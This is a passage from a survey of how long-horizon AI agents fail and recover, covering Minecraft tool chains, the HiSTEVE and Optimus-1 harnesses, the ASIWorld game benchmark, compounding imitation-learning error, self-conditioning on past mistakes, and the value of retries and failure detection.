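The dependency graph shows which later steps a missing item blocks. Without a crafting table, the agent cannot complete seven of the eleven tasks in the sword chain, starting with the wooden pickaxe. Without a furnace, it cannot smelt the ore or craft the sword, but it can still make the stone pickaxe and mine the ore.

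Trying a step without its prerequisite can destroy materials the agent needs later. If an agent mines iron ore with a wooden pickaxe, the block eventually breaks and drops nothing. The agent has lost both the ore and the time spent mining it, and if there is no more ore nearby, it has to search again.

Tools also wear out. If the stone pickaxe breaks after mining one piece of ore, a new one takes three more cobblestones and two sticks. An agent that started with three logs has just enough wood left for this. It uses two of its four remaining sticks for the new pickaxe, burns one stick and its last plank to smelt the ore, and uses the last stick for the sword. This works only if the agent can get back to its crafting table, since a new table takes four planks. If a second pickaxe breaks, the agent will need more wood even if it can reach the table.

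Tang and colleagues built three of their LongBench tasks around setbacks like these. In one, the agent's tool breaks; in another, its usual fuel is unavailable; and in the third, it has failed to pick up an item it needs. HiSTEVE reached the goal in 14.3% of attempts at these recovery tasks, compared with 42.9% for ordinary gathering and crafting tasks. The best of the other agents managed 2.9% on recovery. The two groups of tasks have different goals, so the gap between them can't be attributed entirely to the setbacks, but none of the agents was good at recovering.

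### Half-finished screens, lost places and lost time

A failed step can also leave the screen in a bad state for the next one. Suppose that while crafting the sword, the controller places the stick and one ingot correctly but drops the other ingot one square to the side, so no sword appears. The controller runs out of the steps allowed for the sub-goal, and when the harness calls it again, it starts with an open menu and a half-filled grid.

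In LongBench, Tang and colleagues repeatedly saw the controller place part of a recipe correctly but fail to collect the result or fix a wrong square. The next call then began from a screen unlike those in the controller's training data.

HiSTEVE's design could add to the problem. The controller has separate internal settings for menus and for the open world, and the sub-goal determines which it uses. If a crafting screen stayed open when the harness moved on to mining, the controller would use its open-world settings, and its commands to turn the agent's head would only move the cursor. The harness's image check should normally detect an open menu.

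Errors in spatial memory also recurred in LongBench. An agent may pass iron ore while it has only a wooden pickaxe, planning to come back with a better one. Tang and colleagues found that HiSTEVE could find a useful area but later fail to recall the view or position precisely enough to return. The harm depends on what the agent has lost. It can make a new crafting table from four planks, but if it forgets where an ore deposit is, it has to search again, and searching for ore is already the slow part of the chain.

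An agent can recover from nearly all of these failures if it has enough time. Optimus-1's average successful sword attempt left a little over five minutes of the ten-minute limit. An agent that has burned its sticks has time for a three-minute trip to a tree, but probably not for a second one. Tang and colleagues likewise report in LongBench that HiSTEVE could often have recovered from a local failure, but repeated attempts left too little of the budget for the rest of the chain.

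They do not give counts for the three patterns, so it's unclear which did the most damage. Their totals cast doubt on their claim that HiSTEVE often got through a meaningful part of a long task before failing. HiSTEVE reached 25.0% of the final goals and 28.6% of all milestones. If the successful attempts reached all their milestones and had a typical number of them, they account for 25 of those 28.6 points, and the failed attempts reached only about 5% of their own milestones. If the successes came mainly on tasks with few milestones, the failed attempts got further than that.

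### Mistakes that surface later

Suppose the agent breaks two blocks of iron ore and the harness counts the ore as collected. This is a false completion, because the ore is still lying on the cave floor. The agent walks back to its furnace with nothing to smelt. If the harness records this as a smelting failure, it will make the controller retry smelting, which cannot work. Meanwhile the ore may disappear, since Minecraft removes dropped items after about five minutes.

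A wrong plan can cause the same delay even if the controller carries out every step correctly. For example, GLM-4V mistakenly planned to smelt cobblestone before crafting a stone pickaxe. In the sword chain, an agent following this plan with the minimum of eleven cobblestones would use eight to build a furnace and smelt the other three. Each step would succeed, but the agent could not make the pickaxe from smelted stone. It would need three more cobblestones, and it would have burned all its spare wood on the smelting.

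In both cases the chain stops at a step that did not cause the failure. An evaluator who checks the inventory for iron ore could tell when the false completion happened, whatever the harness recorded. The same evaluator would miss the burned sticks, because the agent reached the "craft sticks" milestone long before it burned them.

### Failures with and without an error message

Some failures produce a message. For example, if an agent uses a "craft" command without the ingredients, the software can return a message that they are missing. Many other failures are silent, especially for an agent that plays with mouse and keyboard. The result square stays empty, or the ore breaks and drops nothing, and burning the last stick doesn't look like a failure at all.

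Lin, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) found in *ASIWorld* that agents handle the two kinds very differently. ASIWorld is an online survival game for AI agents. Each agent controls a character that has to eat and rest, and can gather materials, craft equipment, build a shelter and fight through dungeons. The character keeps its possessions and buildings throughout, and materials it wastes are not restored. An agent can send single actions or write programs that keep running between its decisions.

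The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code, all with the same instructions and tools and without web search. The models entered a new shared world at the same moment and played for seven hours. The overall score is out of 100, with combat weighted at 35%, crafting at 30%, survival at 20% and building at 15%.

| Model | Overall score | Shelter pieces, of 37 | Door lock | Deepest floor | Bosses beaten |
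|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.7 | 0 | No | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 37 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.0 | 37 | No | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.9 | 37 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Wonder | 44.8 | 37 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.9 | 37 | No | 2 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 31.4 | 36 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 30.0 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.6 | 2 | No | 1 | 0 |
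| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.2 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.5 | 0 | No | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 22.3 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.7 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5 | 12 | No | 0 | 0 |

Most agents eventually recovered from failures that the game made obvious. Every agent that ran out of food later found some and ate, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one. With one exception, agents that lacked materials for a recipe or lost a fight later completed a craft or won a fight.

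This definition of recovery is generous because it counts a later win against any opponent, after any number of tries. MiMo-V2.6-Pro tried to build on invalid sites 468 times and had only seven sites accepted, or about 67 rejections for each success. Lin and colleagues report that stronger models changed their programs after a rejection, while weaker ones often repeated the command until it worked. MiMo had time for this in a seven-hour game, and it finished 36 of the 37 shelter pieces. In a ten-minute Minecraft episode, repeated attempts could easily use up the available time.

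The agents did worse when they got no signal that a step was missing. Five agents finished all 37 pieces of the shelter, after hundreds of trips to gather and carry materials. The piece counter did not include the door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. The game's guide describes the lock on the same page as the shelter. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder went on to fit one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra left it out and turned to other things once the counter reached 37/37.

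The lock makes up 3/11 of the building score, so each of them lost about four points overall by leaving it out. With a lock, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have scored 50.1 and finished first.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused during the long building job, and that a step without a counter was easy to overlook by the end. This is plausible, but the evidence is two omissions in a single run, and three other agents saw the same counter and still remembered the lock. The agents' instructions were to read the guide and play the character, so the two that skipped the lock might instead have decided they didn't need it.

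Poor preparation was more widespread. Twelve of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots. They could still enter the dungeons, but only four of the 14 agents got past the first floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and beat two bosses. It may have done well because of the equipment or because it was a better player in general, and one run is not enough to tell which.

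### Controllers that leave familiar ground

Many Minecraft controllers learn by imitating recordings of human play. The recordings mostly show competent play, so they contain few examples of an ingot in the wrong square or a player stuck behind the furnace. Once a controller makes a mistake, it may face a situation that its training never covered. It is then more likely to make another, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

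Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Let *T* be the number of steps and *ε* the probability that the controller chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the *expert* encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total. Then:

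*J*(controller) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

The square arises because the controller has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra loss is at most 0.1 over 10 steps and at most 10 over 100 steps, so making the task ten times as long makes the maximum loss a hundred times as large.

This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues point to problems where the cost does grow this way, but the cost is much lower for a controller that gets back on course after a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, which human players don't do. It also notes that the extra cost cannot exceed *T*.

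That ceiling matters in Minecraft. A ten-minute sword attempt has 12,000 steps, so *T*²*ε* exceeds *T* if the controller departs from the expert's choice more than once in 12,000 actions. Above that error rate, we learn nothing from the formula except that every step could go wrong, which we already knew.

The square also applies only to costs that add up from step to step, such as wasted time. If the task is scored only as a pass or fail at the end, the controller's success rate is at most *Tε* below the expert's. This is because the controller succeeds whenever the expert does if it never departs from the expert's actions, and the chance that it departs at least once is at most *Tε*.

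Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost is at most *uTε*, which grows linearly with *T* if *u* stays fixed. Here *ε* is the controller's error rate in the situations that it reaches *itself*, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent turns its head too far, an expert can correct it in a moment, so *u* is small. If it drops its only ingots into lava, even an expert has to go back for more ore, so *u* is larger. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T*, and the bound grows with *T*² again.

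To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger. The controller acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the controller trains on the enlarged dataset. The cycle then repeats many times. DAgger helps on many problems, though *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, even being able to query an expert brings no improvement over plain imitation.

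Tang and colleagues also trained their controller on its own attempts, using rewards from the game instead of an expert. Its success rate on short tasks rose from 65% to 81%, but success on the long tasks stayed at 14.3% in a version without the full harness. LongBench has only 14 tasks, so a modest gain could easily go undetected, but the result suggests that a controller can improve a lot at single steps without the whole agent improving much at chains of steps.

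### Past mistakes in a model's own history

Language models that plan or act over many turns usually read a record of what they have done so far, so their mistakes can also spread through that record. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs each of a set of common five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

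All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just an early mistake carried forward.

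Accuracy might fall during a long task because the record of earlier answers grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added more wrong answers to the record. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

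Larger models coped better with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but wrong answers in the record still lowered their accuracy. Asking models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect either. However, the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read these models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

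An agent in a game cannot ignore its history as easily as a model in the addition task, which needs only the latest total and the new number. A Minecraft agent needs a record of where it left the furnace and which attempts have failed. Lin and colleagues set the reasoning effort to "high" for all their agents, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro still received 468 rejections. This looks like self-conditioning, although a model that could not find a better action would behave the same way.

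That ambiguity also affects Sinha and colleagues' estimate for more realistic tasks. They reviewed failed attempts annotated by other researchers, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the attempt collapsed. About 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, looked similar to self-conditioning, compared with 33% in WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. These figures come from reading descriptions by hand, and Sinha and colleagues note that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks. Nobody rewrote the agents' histories to test whether they would have done better without the earlier mistakes, so the figures show only how often self-conditioning could have played a part.

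### How often different kinds of failure occur

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted failures into seven categories. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 at tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. None of the tests used Minecraft, but the categories fit the sword chain well:

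| Category | What goes wrong | Example with the iron sword |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change, or the agent misses a change | It doesn't notice that its pickaxe has broken |
| Instruction | The task is unclear, or the agent misreads it | It makes a stone sword |
| Planning error | The agent chooses wrong steps or a wrong order | It smelts its cobblestone before crafting the pickaxe |
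| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an earlier mistake | It goes to smelt ore that it never picked up |
| Memory limitation | Information drops out of the agent's record | The record no longer contains the location of the ore |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores information still in its record | It burns a stick that it had noted it must keep |
| False assumption | The agent acts on a belief it hasn't checked | It assumes that a wooden pickaxe can mine iron ore |

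The first four categories, which Wang and colleagues say arise while the agent works through the task, made up 72.5% of the failures. The last three, which they trace to the agent's design, made up 27.5%. They consider history error accumulation, memory limitation and catastrophic forgetting rare in short tasks, and report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer.

A language model assigned most of these labels. On 40 failed attempts, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61. Labeling is difficult partly because one failure can fit several categories. For example, an agent that leaves its ore on the ground has missed a change in its surroundings, and when it then walks to the furnace, it is also building on an earlier mistake. The split between 72.5%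 and 27.5% therefore depends partly on which label the judge chose in such cases.

Success rates fell most steeply in the robot arm tests. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks, then in 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 4%. In these tests, the model wrote its entire plan before the arms moved, so every failure during the work was silent. In one attempt, the plan had the right arm pick up a cube and go straight to a second without putting the first one down. The arm tried to grasp the second cube with its gripper already full, then moved on to a third.

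## Detecting a failed step and recovering

An agent can recover from a failed sub-goal if it notices the problem and has time left to fix it. For example, it can move an ingot that it dropped in the wrong square, or find another tree if it runs out of sticks. Li and colleagues write in their Optimus-1 paper that the failure of any sub-goal stops the ones after it, so the whole task fails, but this is true only of a sub-goal that stays failed.

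### What a second try is worth

Suppose a chain has 12 steps and an agent succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. With one try per step, it finishes 0.8^12 ≈ 7% of chains. If it gets a second, independent try at each step, both tries fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Success per step rises to 96%, and the agent finishes 0.96^12 ≈ 61% of chains.

To use its second try, the agent has to know that the first one failed. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *f* the share of failed first tries that the agent wrongly accepts as done. The success rate per step is then:

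*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *p*

With an *f* of 14%, this comes to 93.8% per step and 46% for the chain.

| Tries at each step | Success per step | Success over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 7% |
| Two, independent, every failure noticed | 96% | 61% |
| Two, independent, 14% of first failures accepted as done | 93.8% | 46% |
| Two, every failure noticed, but the second try works only half the time | 90% | 28% |

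Extra tries help less when detection is imperfect, because the agent may mistake any failed try for a success. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the agent accepts a failed try with probability *f*, its success rate per step can't exceed *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)) even with unlimited tries. That limit is 96.6% here. At that rate, the agent would finish 66% of chains, whereas one that noticed every failure would eventually finish them all.

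All these figures are illustrative. Real retries are not independent, because whatever caused the first failure is often still present on the second try, as in the last row of the table. The formula also treats every false completion as fatal, although an agent that reaches the furnace without its ore can sometimes go back for it.

Retries also use time that later steps may need. With two tries allowed per step, a successful chain takes 14 tries on average instead of 12.

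### Optimus-1's reflector

Optimus-1 checks on itself at regular intervals with a component called the reflector. GPT-4V, the model that also writes the plan, compares an image from before the sub-goal began with the current one and gives one of three answers:

- **Complete:** the sub-goal is done, and the controller moves to the next one.
- **Continue:** the sub-goal isn't done, but the agent is in good condition and likely to succeed.
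- **Replan:** the sub-goal isn't done and the agent is in trouble, so the planner has to revise the plan.

The instructions to GPT-4V define trouble mostly in physical terms, such as hunger, poor health or danger. For a replan, the model must also indicate whether the agent has fallen, is trapped or is in water. None of these conditions fits an agent in perfect health that is hitting iron ore with a wooden pickaxe, so under these instructions it could well be labelled "continue". However, in one example from Li and colleagues, the reflector went beyond the wording of the instructions and requested a new plan after a crafting step failed.

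To help GPT-4V judge, the reflector retrieves past cases of all three outcomes from a store of earlier attempts. Li and colleagues tested what each part of the agent contributes on 18 of their 67 tasks, including the iron sword:

| Version | Stone tasks | Iron tasks | Diamond tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | 25.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning and reflection | 47.37% | 18.11% | 1.11% |
| The same, with the recipe graph | 69.63% | 38.33% | 2.42% |
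| Full system, with past cases as well | 94.26% | 53.33% | 9.59% |

Reflection nearly doubled success on stone tasks and made iron tasks possible. But it was used both to decide when to move on and to call for a new plan, and the test doesn't separate the effects of the two. Li and colleagues also added reflection only to a planner that lacked the recipe graph, so some of its benefit may have come from catching bad plans that the graph would have prevented.

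The last row is better evidence about how much accurate checking helps. Adding past cases raised success on stone tasks by 25 percentage points, and since the planner doesn't use them, they can help only by improving the reflector's judgement. The true gain may be smaller, because the version without past cases scored 69.63% on stone tasks, while what seems to be the same system scored 79.26% in a separate test of which cases help.

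That second test also showed that keeping failed cases helps. The agent completed 53.33% of iron tasks when it could consult both successful and failed cases, compared with 46.98% with only successful ones and 45.47% with only failed ones.

### How HiSTEVE hands over and checks a step

HiSTEVE (Tang et al., October 2026) has one component to decide when the controller should stop and another to decide whether the step succeeded.

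Its planner, GPT-4o, works from a library of sub-goal templates. Each template states when the sub-goal applies, what success and failure look like on screen, and how many steps the controller may use. The harness removes the templates that don't currently apply, and the planner picks one of the rest and fills in the details, such as which ore to mine. People wrote the templates by hand, so the planner can't set a kind of sub-goal that nobody foresaw.

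The controller is a seven-billion-parameter model that turns the instruction and the current image into key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. It receives no earlier images, so when the harness repeats an instruction, the controller has no record of what it just tried. If the screen hasn't changed either, the controller is likely to repeat its mistake.

The completion detector stops the controller when two estimates in a row pass its threshold. The harness then looks at the recent images and records a success, a failure or an "interrupted" step, meaning that the images don't settle the matter. It has three options:

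- **Advance** if the images confirm that the step is complete.
- **Recover** if the problem is local, such as a lost target, a half-finished menu or an item that the agent made but didn't collect.
- **Replan** if recovery keeps failing, the sub-goal no longer makes sense or the scene has changed a lot.

Suppose the agent breaks a block of iron ore and the detector signals completion while the ore is still on the ground. The harness counts a gathering step as complete only when the item is in the inventory, so it should have the agent pick up the ore instead of sending it to the furnace.

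For goals that require several of an item, the harness keeps the count itself. It repeats a short gathering task and updates the number still needed, *r*, by the newly confirmed gain, Δ:

*r*(new) = max(0, *r*(old) − Δ)

An agent that needs three logs and has just obtained one gets the same short task again with *r* = 2, the number of logs it still needs. This prevents it from counting the same log twice or chopping wood after it has enough.

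HiSTEVE has four memory stores. Working memory holds the goal, confirmed progress, remaining requirements and recent failures. Episodic memory records what each call to the controller achieved and the resources it used. Procedural memory holds task dependencies that the agent has learned from confirmed successes, and world memory holds landmarks. Tang and colleagues block access to episodic records from earlier runs on the same seed to stop the agent from replaying a known route.

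### How accurate the detector is

The detector has 1.4 billion parameters. It looks at four images from the previous 0.8 seconds and also receives the controller's internal representation of the current image and instruction. Tang and colleagues compared it with general-purpose models on their 4,674 moments of human play:

| Model | Correct | Unfinished tasks judged finished | Finished tasks judged unfinished |
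|---|---|---|---|
| HiSTEVE's detector | 86.3% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 27.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 50.2% | 3.7% | 95.8% |

Qwen3.5 almost always answered "unfinished", which was the right answer in half the cases.

The detector had an advantage over the general-purpose models because Tang and colleagues trained it for this job on other recordings from the same collection, while those models had only an instruction. The test also used only human play. A crafting grid that the controller has half filled and then abandoned may look unlike anything in the recordings, so the detector could be less accurate when something has gone wrong, which is when its answer matters most.

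The detector runs before every action, so its 14% error rate is per moment, not per step. If it gave false signals independently at this rate, two in a row would occur after about 58 checks on average, or roughly three seconds. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so errors probably come in clusters, with many false signals on some steps and none on others. Either way, the harness can't simply trust the detector. The retry example therefore uses 14% only as a stand-in, not as a measurement of how often HiSTEVE accepts a failed step.

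That depends on how accurate the harness's second check is, which Tang and colleagues do not report. The nearest figure is GPT-4o's 69.8% in the detector test, but in that test it was given only five images and no description of what success should look like.

### LongBench and its two main comparisons

LongBench, the set of 14 long tasks with 49 hidden milestones, gives the agent only the final goal. Eleven tasks start with an empty inventory in an ordinary survival world. They include making an iron tool, returning to a camp and cooking dinner. The other three test recovery by starting from prepared setbacks.

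Tang and colleagues don't state how many attempts each agent made. Some agents scored 0.7% on a group of tasks, and a score that low requires at least 134 attempts at the group if every attempt counts equally. The published standard deviations are consistent with seven rounds of 20 attempts per group, or 560 attempts per agent. For the comparisons between versions of HiSTEVE, Tang and colleagues say only that they averaged the scores over repeated evaluations.

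The table shows five of these versions. MineStudio Bench and OpenHA are two collections of short tasks.

| Version | MineStudio Bench | OpenHA | LongBench goals | LongBench milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play only | 50.4% | 29.5% | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| With training on game knowledge | 65.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 80.7% | 37.7% | 14.3% | 21.9% |
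| Trained controller, handover after a fixed time | 81.2% | 37.8% | 10.7% | 17.9% |
| Trained controller, full harness | 85.0% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 28.6% |

The reinforcement learning stage was meant to help the controller recover when it strays from the human recordings. Tang and colleagues ran several attempts from the same starting point and rewarded the better ones. They also looked for moments when a successful and a failed attempt had the same items and the same screen, and trained the controller to prefer what the successful attempt did next. This avoids penalising the sound early actions of an attempt that failed later.

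This training raised the score on MineStudio Bench by 15.6 percentage points but left the LongBench score unchanged. If every step in a four-step chain had improved that much, the chain's success rate would have risen from 18% to 42% under the product rule. Tang and colleagues conclude that a better controller isn't enough to coordinate long tasks.

Another possible explanation is that the training made the controller much better at tasks like those in MineStudio Bench but only slightly better in general. In the OpenHA column, the same training raised success by only 2.4 percentage points. Earlier training that added game knowledge raised OpenHA success by 5.8 points and doubled the LongBench score. A controller that improved as much on OpenHA as on MineStudio Bench might well have done better on LongBench.

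In the second comparison, Tang and colleagues kept the controller and GPT-4o fixed and changed only the harness. The simpler harness gave control back after a set time, whether or not the step was finished. Success on LongBench was 10.7% with the simpler harness and 25.0% with the full one, while scores on short tasks hardly changed. If each version had 560 attempts, those rates correspond to 60 and 140 successes, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

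Those attempts would still cover only 14 tasks on fixed seeds. If two tasks went from never succeeding to always succeeding, the gain would be about this size, and Tang and colleagues don't publish the simpler version's results for each task.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The reinforcement learning version in the third row has the same training and also lacks the full harness, but it scored 14.3%. Compared with that version, the full harness raised success by three quarters instead of more than doubling it.

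The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from recovery, because the full harness changes handover timing, checking, memory, local repairs and replanning all at once. Tang and colleagues recorded every local recovery attempt and every new plan. If they published how many of those attempts worked, readers could see whether HiSTEVE mostly repairs failures or avoids them by stopping the controller at the right time.

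The full system's milestone score is only slightly above its goal score, although the two are averaged differently. Tang and colleagues state that progress can substantially exceed final success, which fits the weaker versions better. With the fixed-time handover, for example, the agent reached 17.9% of milestones but only 10.7% of goals.

### Steps that repetition cannot fix

Repeating a failed step works when the failure is partly due to chance. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied steps on which a language model makes the same mistake repeatedly. They used two puzzles unrelated to Minecraft and gave the models the winning strategy, so any failure came from carrying it out.

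In the harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them and must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces of each colour, this takes 195 moves. The model made each move in a separate call that included only the current board, so it never saw its earlier mistakes.

The model almost always got most moves right, but it got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time. It usually made the error when copying out the new board. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, tended to leave out one red piece from a long row of red pieces.

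A common remedy is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. In this test, an answer won once it was three votes ahead. With 11 pieces per colour, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 13, the model failed every time, with or without voting, because its most common answer on a hard step is wrong, and more votes make that answer more likely to win.

LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, instead varies the starting point of the model's predictions. It asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current board and from the one before it. The program discards predictions that contradict the moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs.

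An earlier start can help, as it did in one 15-piece puzzle. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward.

LEAD misses a step that the model *always* gets wrong in the same way, because the replies match and the program accepts them. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 gave matching wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of replies from 17 to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than voting. For o4-mini and 13 pieces, it used about seven million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

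A Minecraft agent has an advantage over these models because it can see from the game whether a try worked. Voting fails once the model errs more than half the time, but an agent that can recognise success needs to succeed only once. If it crafts correctly in 40% of independent tries, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in five. Retrying fails only on a step with almost no chance of success, such as a sub-goal from a wrong plan or a menu state that always leads the controller to the same wrong click. It then makes more sense to change the situation, for instance by closing the crafting table and starting with an empty grid. Asking another model might also work, since different models mostly struggled with different steps in the puzzle.

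*StructAgent* tries to match the response to the cause of the failure. Its harness checks whether the last attempt lacked evidence of success, conflicted with a confirmed result, repeated a strategy that kept failing or met an obstacle in the environment. It then chooses to retry, replan, run another check, repair the environment or ask a person for help. It can also withdraw a confirmed result when new evidence contradicts it, which would be useful for an agent that has burned the sticks it made earlier.

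The main evidence for this design comes from computer tasks such as editing spreadsheets. StructAgent raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%, but another harness, Agent S3, reached 60.2% with the same model. Most of the gain may therefore come from having a good harness, whether or not it includes targeted recovery.

### Finding the first mistake in a failed run

An agent has to find where it went wrong before it can undo a mistake, and researchers need the same information to prevent the next one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of agents repairing software, working in a computer terminal or analysing biological data. They didn't test embodied agents, and they say it is an open question whether the same patterns hold for them.

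A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Judging by what the agent knew is important because it separates mistakes from bad luck, such as exploring a cave that turns out to have no iron. Burning sticks that the agent knows it needs is a mistake.

After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs they never noticed the mistake, according to language models that read the agents' reasoning. When nothing was visibly wrong, the agents noticed the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

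Feedback from the environment seems to have mattered more than whether the agents noticed their mistakes. In software repair, the agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests revealed that something was wrong and passing tests confirmed the repair. In the terminal tasks, they usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as tentative because the samples were small, but it fits Lin and colleagues' finding that agents in ASIWorld handled visible errors better than silent ones.

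Mistakes also came in runs. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This is strong evidence that steps don't all have the same independent chance of failure. It doesn't prove that each mistake caused the next, since a hard task would also produce many mistakes close together.

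Failures like these are hard to trace. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake, and the best of them picked the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the failed runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

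Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels and used it to choose the most promising of several complete runs of the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs.

Choosing between finished runs requires several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy to arrange by copying a software project. A Minecraft researcher could restart a saved world, but an agent in the middle of its only episode has to recover in the world it is in. For that, it would need a model like Scout to flag the mistake while there was still time to act. Rahman and colleagues propose this use but did not test it.

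## What measured success rates show about current agents

An agent's success rate includes attempts in which a step failed but the agent noticed and repaired the failure. On the largest shared set of long Minecraft tasks, the best agent of 2025 made iron items in about half its attempts, and gold or diamond items in about one in ten. These rates depend heavily on test conditions, sometimes more than on the agent.

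### The route to diamonds in 2022 and 2023

Baker and colleagues' 2022 agent, VPT, made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. DEPS, released a year later, uses a language model to write a plan, explain any failure and plan again. Li and colleagues list its success rates as 80.0% for a wooden pickaxe, 73.3% for a stone pickaxe, 10.0% for an iron pickaxe and 0.6% for a diamond.

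DEPS, the newer agent, did much worse than VPT on this route, but it accepts any goal stated in words. VPT takes no instructions and received special training for this route.

That training lowered the average score on other tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of VPT on 30 atomic tasks, one that only imitated human players and one with further training for diamonds. The imitation version averaged 0.38 and the diamond version 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for finding a village fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Neither version receives the task as input, so these scores measure only how often its usual behavior happens to suit the task, and a player that usually digs for ore will come across fewer villages.

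### Four agents and ten volunteers

The 67-task benchmark that Li and colleagues built for Optimus-1 allows a broader comparison. The comparison includes JARVIS-1, a 2023 agent that stores its past plans and images and consults them when planning. The last column gives the average for the ten human volunteers.

| Group | DEPS | JARVIS-1 | Optimus-1 | Optimus-2 | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
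| Wood | 77.0% | 93.8% | 98.6% | 99% | 100% |
| Stone | 48.5% | 89.2% | 92.4% | 93% | 100% |
| Iron | 16.4% | 36.2% | 46.7% | 53% | 86.0% |
| Gold | 0% | 7.2% | 8.5% | 9% | 17.3% |
| Diamond | 0.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 13% | 17.0% |
| Redstone | 0% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 28% | 33.3% |
| Armour | 10.0% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 21% | 28.5% |

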